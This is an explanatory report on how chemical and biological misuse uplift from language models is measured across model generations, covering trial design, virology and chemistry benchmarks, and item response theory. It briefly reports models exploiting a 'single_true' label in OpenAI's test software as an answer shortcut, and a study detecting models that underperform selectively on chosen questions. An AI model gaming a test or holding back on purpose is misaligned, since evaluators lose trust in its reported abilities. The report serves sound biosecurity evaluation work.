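# Measuring how chemical and biological misuse uplift from language models changes across model generations

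## What uplift means and what is compared between model generations

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, scientific papers and textbooks included, and answer questions in ordinary language. Students and laboratory scientists use them to learn chemistry and biology, and someone who wanted to build a chemical or biological weapon could do the same. Misuse uplift is the extra help such a person would get: the difference between what someone achieves with a model and what the same kind of person achieves without it. Researchers, developers and government institutes have been trying to measure this difference since 2023. Developers replace their models every few months, so a single measurement soon goes out of date, and much of the interest lies in how uplift changes from one model generation to the next. (A generation here means either a release that replaces an earlier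 model from the same developer, or the group of leading models available at one time.)

Uplift is measured against a comparison condition in which people lack the model but may use other tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts only what a user gains beyond search engines, public documents and ordinary software. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, also measures against public tools. An alarming answer therefore provides no uplift if a search engine returns the same text in a minute.

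However, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents several conflicting senses of "uplift": any gain in human performance from AI, help to bad actors only, and, in one OpenAI document, the change in a model's own performance from version to version. The last sense can mislead people comparing generations, because a higher score shows that the new model has improved but not that a person can do more with it.

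### Ratios, differences and odds

Suppose 2 of 100 novices succeed at a task using only the internet, and 6 of another 100 succeed using the internet and a model. The model has tripled the success rate and raised it by four percentage points. On an easier task, where 50 succeed without the model and 54 with it, the difference is again four points but the ratio is only 1.08. Multiplying the difference by the number of attempts gives an estimate of how many more would succeed. The ratio shows how far the model has lowered a barrier that used to stop nearly everyone.

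Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio U = HAI/H, the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. They value it because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks. When H is zero the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a real trial, however, an infinite ratio may only reflect a small sample. If none of 20 control participants succeeds, the true success rate without the model could still be as high as about 14%.

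The ratio also depends on the scale's lower and upper limits. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should plan to detect, but on a 100-point test that ratio is impossible if the control group scores above 20. Gupta and colleagues instead use the difference between scores, which must be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. A rise from 5 points to 12 fails this rule although its ratio is 2.4, while a rise from 60 to 72 can pass with a ratio of 1.2. Because ratios and differences can rank results differently, a reader needs both raw scores.

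Some studies compare the odds of success rather than success rates. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high, not 4.7 times.

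### Knowledge, answers and accomplishments

Studies of successive models compare a model's knowledge, the answers its released version gives, and what people accomplish with it. A developer can change any one of these without changing the others much. More training on scientific text adds knowledge. Safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a released model refuse or block dangerous requests, change the answers it gives. What people accomplish depends on both the knowledge and the answers, and also on who is using the model.

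In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured knowledge and answers separately in twelve commercial models released over 41 months. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions generally rose within each developer's series. Changes in resistance to an automated tester that repeatedly pressed for harmful content differed between developers. On a 100-point scale, resistance rose from 65 to 96 across OpenAI's GPT models, but only from 60 to 73 across those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When models did answer, their answers did not become less harmful in any series. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the highest resistance score and also gave the most harmful answers when it answered. An AI grader assigned these harm scores and scored answers much higher than human experts did, so the scores are more useful for ranking models than as absolute measures of harm.

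So a newer model can be more knowledgeable but refuse ordinary users more often. The UK AI Security Institute found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. Accurate measurements could lead someone to conclude that danger had fallen if they looked only at refusals, or risen if they looked only at knowledge.

None of this involves a human user, so it doesn't show whether people can turn a model's knowledge into results. They may ask the wrong question, miss an error or ignore good advice. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want every study to have three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's output. If a newer model does much better alone but people using it do no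 better than before, they are limited by how they use it or by something it cannot supply.

### The steps between information and harm

Someone who wants to cause harm generally needs knowledge, a workable plan, materials, and the practical skill to carry it out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) therefore treats quiz performance, written planning and laboratory work as separate questions. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses the term "real uplift risk" only for help that carries over into the laboratory, as distinct from help with knowledge. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down.

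Help with one step may barely change the overall chance of success. For example, a novice might have an 80% chance of finding the necessary knowledge, a 50% chance of then making a workable plan, a 25% chance of obtaining materials and a 1% chance of managing the practical work. Multiplying these gives one success per thousand attempts. A model that made good planning certain would double the success rate, but this would add only one success per thousand attempts. A model that raised the chance of managing the practical work from 1% to 10% would multiply the success rate by ten. If the practical work were impossible for this person, perfect planning would not change the outcome.

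The figures are invented, and multiplying them oversimplifies the problem because a better plan can make the practical work easier, people who fail can try again, and one model may help at several steps at once. The dispute over real-world risk is mainly about how much protection the practical barriers still provide. But the step-by-step structure explains why Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, ask for separate measurements of information gathering, experimental planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure, and why they advise against directly comparing an uplift estimate from a written test with one from a laboratory.

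### Different users, different sciences

Helping a beginner reproduce a known weapon differs from helping an expert create a new one. Developers reflect this difference in their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which their policies call for stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one threshold for "novice" actors and known threats, and a higher one for experts and highly dangerous new threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its threshold for new weapons concerns a well-resourced team that could use a model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.

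One trial cannot measure uplift for both novices and experts. To test novices, researchers can recruit many people with little training and give some of them the model. Experts are harder to test because there are few to recruit, they already do well without help, and the feared outcome is something nobody has done before. Chan and colleagues add that capable groups may gain little in relative terms, but even a modest improvement matters more in absolute terms because these groups have the staff and equipment to act on it. A decline in experts' relative uplift is therefore only weak reassurance.

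The definition of "novice" varies. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in the relevant science and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in it. A chemistry graduate fits Anthropic's description but would have been excluded from the Amazon study's chemistry group.

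Chemistry and biology also need separate measurement. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses their results as the indicator for both sciences. Prioritizing biology is reasonable, but using it to stand in for chemistry is harder to defend. Jin and colleagues found that between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, correct biology answers fell from 85% to 78% while correct chemistry answers rose from 71% to 79%. Testing biology alone would have missed the rise in chemistry. They tested the released versions, so either a stricter filter or lost knowledge could explain the fall in biology.

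Results from human participants also differ between chemistry and biology. In the Amazon study, 527 non-specialists wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. Expert graders rated the model's instruction as expert level or better for 69% of the model-assisted plans in chemistry and 19% in biology. Neither field met the study's test for material uplift, although chemistry came close on the non-scientific parts of plans that participants had first drafted without the model.

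The expert baselines also differ between biology and chemistry. On the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended questions, human experts score 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In relative terms, a model that scored 57% on both sets would score 50% higher than the biology experts but only 19% higher than the chemistry experts.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

A comparison of generations should change only the model and keep the tasks, grading, elicitation (the effort testers make to get a model's best performance), safeguards, participants and comparison condition the same. Otherwise, even the same model can get different results. In a table of past studies, Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a trial in which people drafted plans. Anthropic's next report gave a ratio of 1.5 for the same model in a trial with the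 same kind of task. Different participants, different grading or chance could each explain the gap, which is larger than many of the differences between generations that such trials are meant to detect.

Tasks should stay the same across model generations, but old questions leak into training data and easy ones stop showing differences between strong models. When testers add new tasks, they need to test the older model on them too. The tasks are also substitutes for dangerous ones, since nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether results on one safe task predict results on similar ones before drawing conclusions about a dangerous one. Their proposal is an outline with illustrative numbers, and the checks have not yet been done.

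Graders need the same instructions for every generation. In the Amazon study, graders did not know which plans came from people with access to the model, and a comparison of generations should also hide which model was used. Elicitation covers tools, computing time, specialised training and the user's practice with the system, any of which can make a model look more capable. Anthropic removed safeguards in its planning trials to measure underlying ability. A tester who compared an old model without safeguards to the released version of a new one could record a fall in uplift even though ability had risen.

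Participants can differ between studies even if the recruitment criteria stay the same. People who have used chatbots daily for two years get more out of a given model than beginners do, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers record and analyse participants' experience with AI. It also recommends keeping the model version fixed throughout a trial, because developers sometimes update a model while a study is running.

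The comparison condition causes the most problems. OpenAI measures against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's policy gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for new weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that control participants can use a chatbot after hours. Suppose people score 10 with the old internet, 20 with last year's model and 30 with this year's. Uplift over the old internet has doubled from 10 points to 20. But if the control group's search engine now helps as much as last year's model did, this year's model shows an uplift of 10 points, the same as its predecessor, although people can do more than before. A fixed baseline measures the total change since AI arrived, while a moving one measures what the latest release adds to what everyone already has.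 Both are useful, but a series that switches between them partway through provides neither measurement.

The cleanest way to compare two models is to randomly assign participants in a single trial to the internet alone (the control), the older model or the newer one. The control score then cancels out of the difference in uplift: (new − control) − (old − control) = new − old. Measuring the size of each model's uplift still requires the control group.

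Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for uplift must be. The randomized-trial guidelines set a strict significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, to keep false positives out of a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real danger. They accept 0.05, want at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter, and warn that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide real risks. Gupta and colleagues applied such a correction. The same data could therefore count as uplift in one study and as no finding in another. It is safer to compare generations by the estimated effect and its margin of error than by these verdicts, taking into account the population, task, outcome and comparison condition, all of which the guidelines call for in a well-stated claim. A non-significant result does not show that uplift is absent. Vaccaro and colleagues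 ask researchers who want to claim safety to show that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

Trials of this kind take months, and new models arrive faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a statistical model that predicts uplift from a language model's scores on cheap question tests. They would use its forecasts for minor releases and keep human trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast crosses a preset limit. The idea is sensible, but there is little data to fit the statistical model to. Their table of public studies yields nine ratios from five studies, which used different tasks and scoring. A forecast based on older language models would also be least reliable for a new one that works differently.

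## Question tests: how scores have risen from model to model

Most of the easily collected scores that could be used in such a forecast come from fixed question tests, often called benchmarks. Specialists write the questions and agree on the answers. Testers put the same questions to each new model, usually several times because a model's answers vary, and report the average share it gets right. Human specialists also answer the questions to provide an expert baseline. Once the questions exist, testing another model requires software and computing time but no volunteers or laboratory. According to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, automatically graded question tests made up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers them the only type of evaluation that is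 easy to compare numerically over time and between developers.

### Three widely used tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions, which cover practical laboratory work with viruses. The questions focus on methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses, and leave out overtly hazardous material. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Someone who guessed at random whether each of five statements was true would get the question right about 3% of the time.

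All-or-nothing scoring also lowers the scores of competent people. If someone judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, and the judgements are independent, they would get full credit on about 22% of questions, which is roughly the score of human virologists. At 90% per statement, they would get full credit on 59%, roughly the score of the best models in late 2026. Real questions vary in length and their statements are related, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a nearly threefold gap in scores could come from a much smaller gap in accuracy per statement.

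The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024, uses multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, which lets researchers publish them without revealing the dangerous facts. Researchers also use WMDP to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model.

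LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests skills used in everyday biology research and was not designed to test weapons knowledge. Developers usually report only parts of it, such as ProtocolQA (finding what went wrong in a laboratory procedure), SeqQA (working with DNA and protein sequences), Cloning Scenarios (planning genetic engineering work) and FigQA (reading scientific figures). A high score means a model is useful to biologists, and is relevant to misuse only because some of the same skills would help someone with bad intentions.

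Two developers can report scores on the same test but have run it differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with advice from 23 experts. For any one test, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 criteria, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 no more than 11 of 23. Google also used a version of SecureBio's virology questions with a single correct choice. The answers in that version are easier to guess, so its scores don't belong in the same series as the others.

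### Virology scores from 2024 to 2026

SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to the specialities they had named, but the experts still averaged only 22.1%, according to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The earliest models scored lower. According to SecureBio, a model first outscored the virologists in February 2024, and by spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached 43.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%.

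Models' rankings against individual experts rose too. In AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, GPT-4o outscores 53% of the virologists, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 75%, o1 89% and o3 95%. But newer models sometimes scored lower. An unofficial tracker, TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, lists o1 at 35% in December 2024 and GPT-4.5 Preview at 28% two months later. OpenAI had trained o1, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering.

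Scores kept rising through 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document describing how OpenAI tested the model, gives 55.8%. The newest figure, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), is about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly three points above its predecessor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is alongside it at the top of that report's chart.

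| Model | Date | Score on the virology test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | TakeOverBench |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |
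| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% | SecureBio |

The best OpenAI score rose by about 17 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or a little under one point a month. That rise is far too large to be measurement error. The differences between neighbouring models could be, because changes in the testing software can move a score by just as much.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example of how a change in test software can affect scores. The company had updated the software that presents the virology test's questions and collects the answers, so that newer models could use their extended thinking settings. With the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order although neither model had changed. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the updated version, which is 0.03 above Opus 5's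 score on that version but 0.01 below Opus 5's score on the older one.

Anthropic considers the two versions equivalent and the differences unimportant for its assessment of risk. That is reasonable for judging whether a model exceeds the experts' score of 0.221, since every one of these scores is well above it. But this judgment doesn't help determine which of two models knows more virology.

How refusals are counted can create a similar spread for one model on one test. OpenAI's score for GPT-6 Astra is 55.8% if refusals earn no credit and 63.1% if they all count as correct, which OpenAI uses as a cautious upper bound. The gap implies that the model refused about 7% of the questions, and leaving those out would give about 60%. SecureBio does leave refusals out, and its own testing put the model at about 58%.

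The version tested matters for the same reason. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 with strong biology safeguards. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, which is open only to approved organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A virology score for Fable would partly measure its safeguards, so it would not be comparable with an older Mythos score.

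### SecureBio's dashboard and its test of GPT-5.5

SecureBio's public dashboard avoids some of these problems because SecureBio tests every model with the same procedure and configurations. The dashboard launched with scores on over a dozen measures for models from nine companies, spanning more than three years. It also combines these scores into a single index, using the same statistical approach as Epoch AI's general index of model ability.

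In April 2026 SecureBio had a week's access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter. The more recent version scored 52.0% on the virology test, with a stated margin of 0.3 points, and refused no questions. It outscored every virologist who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier frontier model to do so. The stated margin reflects how little the score changes when testers repeat the same questions. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of practical virology, the uncertainty is about five points either way.

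SecureBio also used three related tests. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on practical molecular biology and 64.7% on work with human pathogens of particular concern. It scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Claude Opus 4, an older model, scored higher on the molecular biology and pathogen tests, but its scores count only the questions it answered. It refused more than half of the questions on the first test and more than 90% on the second. The questions it answered may have been easier, which would inflate its scores, so SecureBio marks such results on its charts.

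Scores can be inconsistent even under a standard procedure. In June, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, but its score in the April assessment was 53.2%. Using the April score, the newer model's improvement would be about fifteen points rather than nine. A different version of the model, different tools or a different treatment of refusals could each explain the discrepancy.

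Improvement has also become less uniform. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than earlier models on the virology and human pathogen tests but worse on the molecular biology and World-Class Biology tests. Because virology scores have risen without interruption, tracking that test alone would miss these declines.

### The UK government's series

The longest government series comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 leading systems released between 2022 and October 2025. It wrote two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with over 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. For comparison, experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

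In 2022 models scored about 40% below the biology experts in relative terms, which works out to a score of roughly 23%. The first model overtook the experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 61%, which was 60% above them in relative terms. The institute's date for models overtaking experts agrees closely with SecureBio's, although the two used different questions, formats and experts. Together, the two series are better evidence than either alone that leading models passed specialists on written biology questions in early 2024.

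The institute reports separate scores for troubleshooting questions, which call for advice on an experiment that has gone wrong. Such advice is closer to what a struggling beginner needs than textbook knowledge is. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first outscored the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested did. The best model's biology score was almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%, or about 83%.

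The institute also tested troubleshooting from photographs, using questions about problems a novice would meet, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on three sets of these questions. Models first outscored the experts in mid-2025, about a year after they had done so on text-only questions. The institute's studies with people test whether this kind of advice helps someone working in a laboratory.

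A model's relative margin over experts is capped by the test's maximum score. If experts score 44%, even a perfect model can be only 127% above them, so the curve must flatten as models approach full marks, whatever happens to their real ability. The institute's charts also plot the best score so far, which can't fall. They are a good record of what the frontier could do at each date, but they wouldn't show a decline from one generation to the next.

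### The thinner record in chemistry

The institute's series is the main public evidence of how chemistry scores have changed over time, but it is less detailed than the biology series. The institute says models passed experts in biology at the start of 2024. It gives no such date for chemistry, where it describes models as "quickly catching up" in 2025. For troubleshooting, it gives a single date for both sciences. The series shows that chemistry scores have risen a good deal and that models' lead over experts was still smaller than in biology, but it is much harder to tell how fast scores rose from one generation to the next.

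Developers add little evidence on chemistry. All four question tests that OpenAI uses for its novice threshold concern biology. Anthropic's automated tests also cover biology, and it assesses chemistry through expert panels. Two of its chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 the same as Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero for usefulness. These three opinions are too far apart to establish a trend. SecureBio's knowledge tests do not cover chemistry either.

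The remaining chemistry evidence comes from WMDP's chemistry questions and occasional academic comparisons, such as the one by Jin and colleagues, in which chemistry and biology scores moved in opposite directions. A chemistry equivalent of the virology test, with practical questions matched to each specialist's field, would fill much of the gap.

### Why a rising score can mislead

A test reaches saturation when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for this reason. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 90% with refusals counted as correct, about the same as earlier models. On TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions based on unpublished laboratory procedures, it scored only 48%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct, yet OpenAI believes this test may also be near saturation.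 Scores can level off well below 100% if, for instance, some questions are ambiguous or the answer key contains errors.

Anthropic treats a virology test score at or above the expert average of 0.221 as notable. Leading models have met that threshold since 2024, so Anthropic learns almost nothing about a new model when it does too. The scores themselves still distinguish between models.

Leaked questions are a worse problem for comparisons between generations. If questions and answers appear online, later models may learn them during training and score higher without understanding more. Older models, trained before the leak, don't get this boost, so the difference looks like progress. WMDP and LAB-Bench are exposed to this problem because their questions are public. The UK institute and OpenAI keep important question sets private, but this prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the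 questions.

Models can also use clues that have nothing to do with the subject. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, which did not use ordinary questions, some versions of a model inferred how many candidates were correct from a label in the testing software containing the words "single_true". Multiple-choice questions can also give away answers, for example through wording that makes the false options stand out. SecureBio wrote a second version of the virology test to resist such shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which is good evidence that these shortcuts do not explain its result.

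Even without shortcuts, recognising a correct statement is easier than producing one. OpenAI therefore turned 108 ProtocolQA questions from LAB-Bench into open-ended ones and had 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience answer them. It set the expert bar at 54%, the 80th percentile of the scientists' scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct. The same model scored nearly twice the equivalent bar on the virology test. The written format can't fully explain this difference, because the model passed the expert bar on TroubleshootingBench, which also requires written answers. Still, the ProtocolQA result counts against concluding from the virology test that models now beat experts at laboratory troubleshooting in general. Open-ended answers can also be misgraded, because another language model usually does the grading.

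The expert baseline is often the least reliable number in the comparison. It can be the score of an average expert (22.1% on the virology test), a strong expert (31% on the same test) or the most common answer in a group of experts (80% on OpenAI's tacit knowledge questions). The definition of an expert also varies. The UK AI Security Institute treated people with four or more years in biosecurity policy, who may know little about laboratory work, as equivalent to PhD holders.

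Individual experts often answer only part of a test, which makes their scores noisy. An expert with a true success rate of 22% who answered ten questions could easily score 10% or 40%. On World-Class Biology, the only specialist whom GPT-5.5 failed to beat had answered two questions. Experts also score lower when they are rushed. A virologist with a few minutes for each question relies mostly on memory, but with an afternoon could read papers or ask a colleague, as people do in real research. A low expert baseline makes models appear to overtake people earlier than they did, but it does not change the difference between one model's score and the next.

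## Placing old and new models on one scale

The difference between two models' scores depends on the questions. Two models that score 90% and 95% on an easy test might score 30% and 47.5% on a harder one, so the gap grows from 5 points to 17.5 although neither model has changed. On a saturated test, the gap between a good model and a much better one can shrink to almost nothing. If the old and new models took different tests, subtracting one percentage from the other is meaningless.

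Item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed for human tests, deals with these problems by estimating each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability on the same scale. A model whose ability is far above a question's difficulty nearly always answers correctly, while a model far below it does no better than guessing. In the example above, the better model's lead in ability is the same on both tests.

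### The formula, worked with two models

Jin and colleagues used a simple version of the method for the knowledge scores in *FUSE*. Their twelve models answered 3,773 questions with four options each, 1,938 in biology and 1,835 in chemistry. For each question:

chance of a correct answer = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The fraction 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))) is the chance that the model can answer without guessing. If it can't, it guesses and is right a quarter of the time. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering without guessing and a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of answering without guessing by about 2.7.

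The researchers calculated each question's difficulty as log((1 − p)/(p − 0.25)), where p is the share of the twelve models that answered it correctly. A question that half the models get right has a difficulty of 0.69, and one that three quarters get right has −0.69. For each model, they then found the ability that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. Finally, they shifted the scale so that the average ability is zero.

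In chemistry, GPT-3.5-Turbo has an ability of −4.09 and GPT-5.5 has an ability of +1.21. On a question of difficulty zero, which is the panel's mean ability, GPT-3.5-Turbo has a 1.6% chance of answering correctly without guessing. Its chance including guesses is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.016, or about 26%. For GPT-5.5, the chances are 77% without guessing and about 83% with it.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's raw score on the whole chemistry bank is 44.0%, and GPT-5.5's is 79.5%. These differ from their 26% and 83% on questions of average difficulty because the bank mixes easy and hard questions. For example, a hypothetical bank could have 28% very easy questions (difficulty −6), 58% average ones (0) and 14% very hard ones (+5). GPT-3.5-Turbo would get about 90% of the easy questions right, 26% of the average ones and 25% of the hard ones, for a total of 44%. GPT-5.5 would get nearly all the easy ones, 83% of the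 average ones and 27% of the hard ones, for a total of 80%. The easy questions raise GPT-3.5-Turbo's total above 26%, and the hard ones bring GPT-5.5's below 83%.

The 5.3-unit gap between the two models means GPT-5.5's odds of knowing any given answer are about 200 times the other model's. On the hardest questions in the example, this difference raises the score by only two points.

### What the knowledge results show

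When every model answers the same questions, the ability scale adds fairly little to raw scores. Jin and colleagues found that the two measures rank models identically in chemistry and almost identically in biology, where the order changes only between models that are nearly tied. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 78.4% of the biology questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 78.2%, but Opus 4.8 has a slightly lower ability estimate. This can happen because the method gives little weight to correct answers on questions far above a model's level, since those answers may well be lucky guesses.

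The scale adds a margin of error for each model, with standard errors from 0.09 to 0.16 units. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 0.40 in chemistry, about two and a half times the standard error of that difference, so the lead is probably real. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead of 0.08 over V4 Flash could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Released | Biology ability | Chemistry ability | Correct, all questions | Correct, hazard-specific questions |
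|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | March 2023 | −2.05 | −4.09 | 55.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −1.22 | −1.20 | 67.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | −1.77 | −0.45 | 68.1% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | +0.24 | +0.02 | 76.9% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | −0.29 | +0.56 | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | +0.77 | −0.11 | 78.1% | 74.0% |
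| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | +1.20 | +0.82 | 82.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | +1.59 | +1.21 | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | +0.53 | +0.37 | 78.6% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | −0.37 | +1.11 | 78.5% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | +1.04 | +0.83 | 82.2% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2026 | +0.82 | +0.45 | 79.6% | 79.3% |

OpenAI's models improved in both sciences, but mostly at different times. Between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, chemistry rose by 3.6 units and biology by only 0.3. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, biology rose by 3.0 and chemistry by 1.3.

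Anthropic's results are harder to interpret. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, biology ability fell by 1.1 units on this scale and chemistry ability rose by 1.2, so the average of the two hardly changed. Jin and colleagues counted blank replies as wrong answers, and the Opus models' service often returned blanks in their separate tests of resistance to pressure. If it also did so here, the biology ability score partly reflects what Anthropic lets the public model say.

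The pattern of answers could help settle this. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed how 192 language models responded to eight tests of refusal, truthfulness and related behaviour. They also instructed some models to be extra cautious on only certain questions, then looked for models that failed easy questions while passing much harder ones. This check caught at least 80% of the altered models, with a false alarm rate of 10%. A filter that blocks particular biology topics ought to produce a similar pattern. The check works poorly when a model holds back equally on every question, because it then looks like a weaker model.

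### Few of the questions concern hazards

Only 304 of FUSE's 3,773 questions concern specific hazards. The rest test the general science that someone would need first, and come from sources such as university-level question sets and the Chinese college entrance examination. Jin and colleagues argue that this general science is what a non-expert lacks, which is a fair reason to measure it. But students need it too, so a model that helps with an entrance examination does not necessarily bring anyone closer to a weapon.

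When the researchers scored only the 304 hazard questions, the ranking of models stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Eleven of the twelve models scored lower than on the full bank, by up to 7.3 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro overtook GPT-5.5, although its lead of 1.3 points is well within the margin of error.

Recent scores on these questions, however, look roughly flat. The three Claude Opus models, released over a year, scored 73.7%, 74.0% and 73.7%. GPT-5.5 scored slightly below GPT-5.4, although it did better on the full bank. With only 304 questions, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so these scores could miss a modest improvement, and blocked answers could mask a larger one. Still, the steady rise in general science knowledge doesn't by itself show that knowledge of hazards has increased in recent releases.

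Even the hazard questions are only loosely related to misuse. The study classifies more than half of them as concerning biological or chemical safety. Of the 304 questions, 265 cover chemistry and 39 cover biology, which is far too few biology questions to track changes from one model to the next. Six of the study's eighteen subject classes have no knowledge questions.

### Which tasks still separate models

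A question is most useful for measuring a model's ability when the outcome is uncertain. In the version of item response theory without guessing, the information from one question is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of success. This product is 0.25 when P is 50% but about 0.01 when P is 99%, so a tester would need roughly 25 times as many of the easier questions to estimate ability equally precisely. Testers can use this formula to find which questions in an ageing test are still useful.

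RAND, an American non-profit research institute, applied item response theory to biology tests in August 2026. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked which new AI capabilities test data can reveal. They combined the statistics with a classification meant to help interpret the tasks. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about the latest models, but some harder tasks still distinguish between them. Recent gains have come mainly on difficult tasks that in theory matter for real-world risk.

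Part of this finding would hold whatever models had learned, because a model can't improve on tasks that its predecessor already completed. Once models can complete the easy tasks, any further gains have to come on hard ones. More importantly, the hard tasks are also the ones thought to matter for misuse. If that is right, an average over all tasks understates recent progress on the tasks that matter, because it includes many tasks on which scores no longer change.

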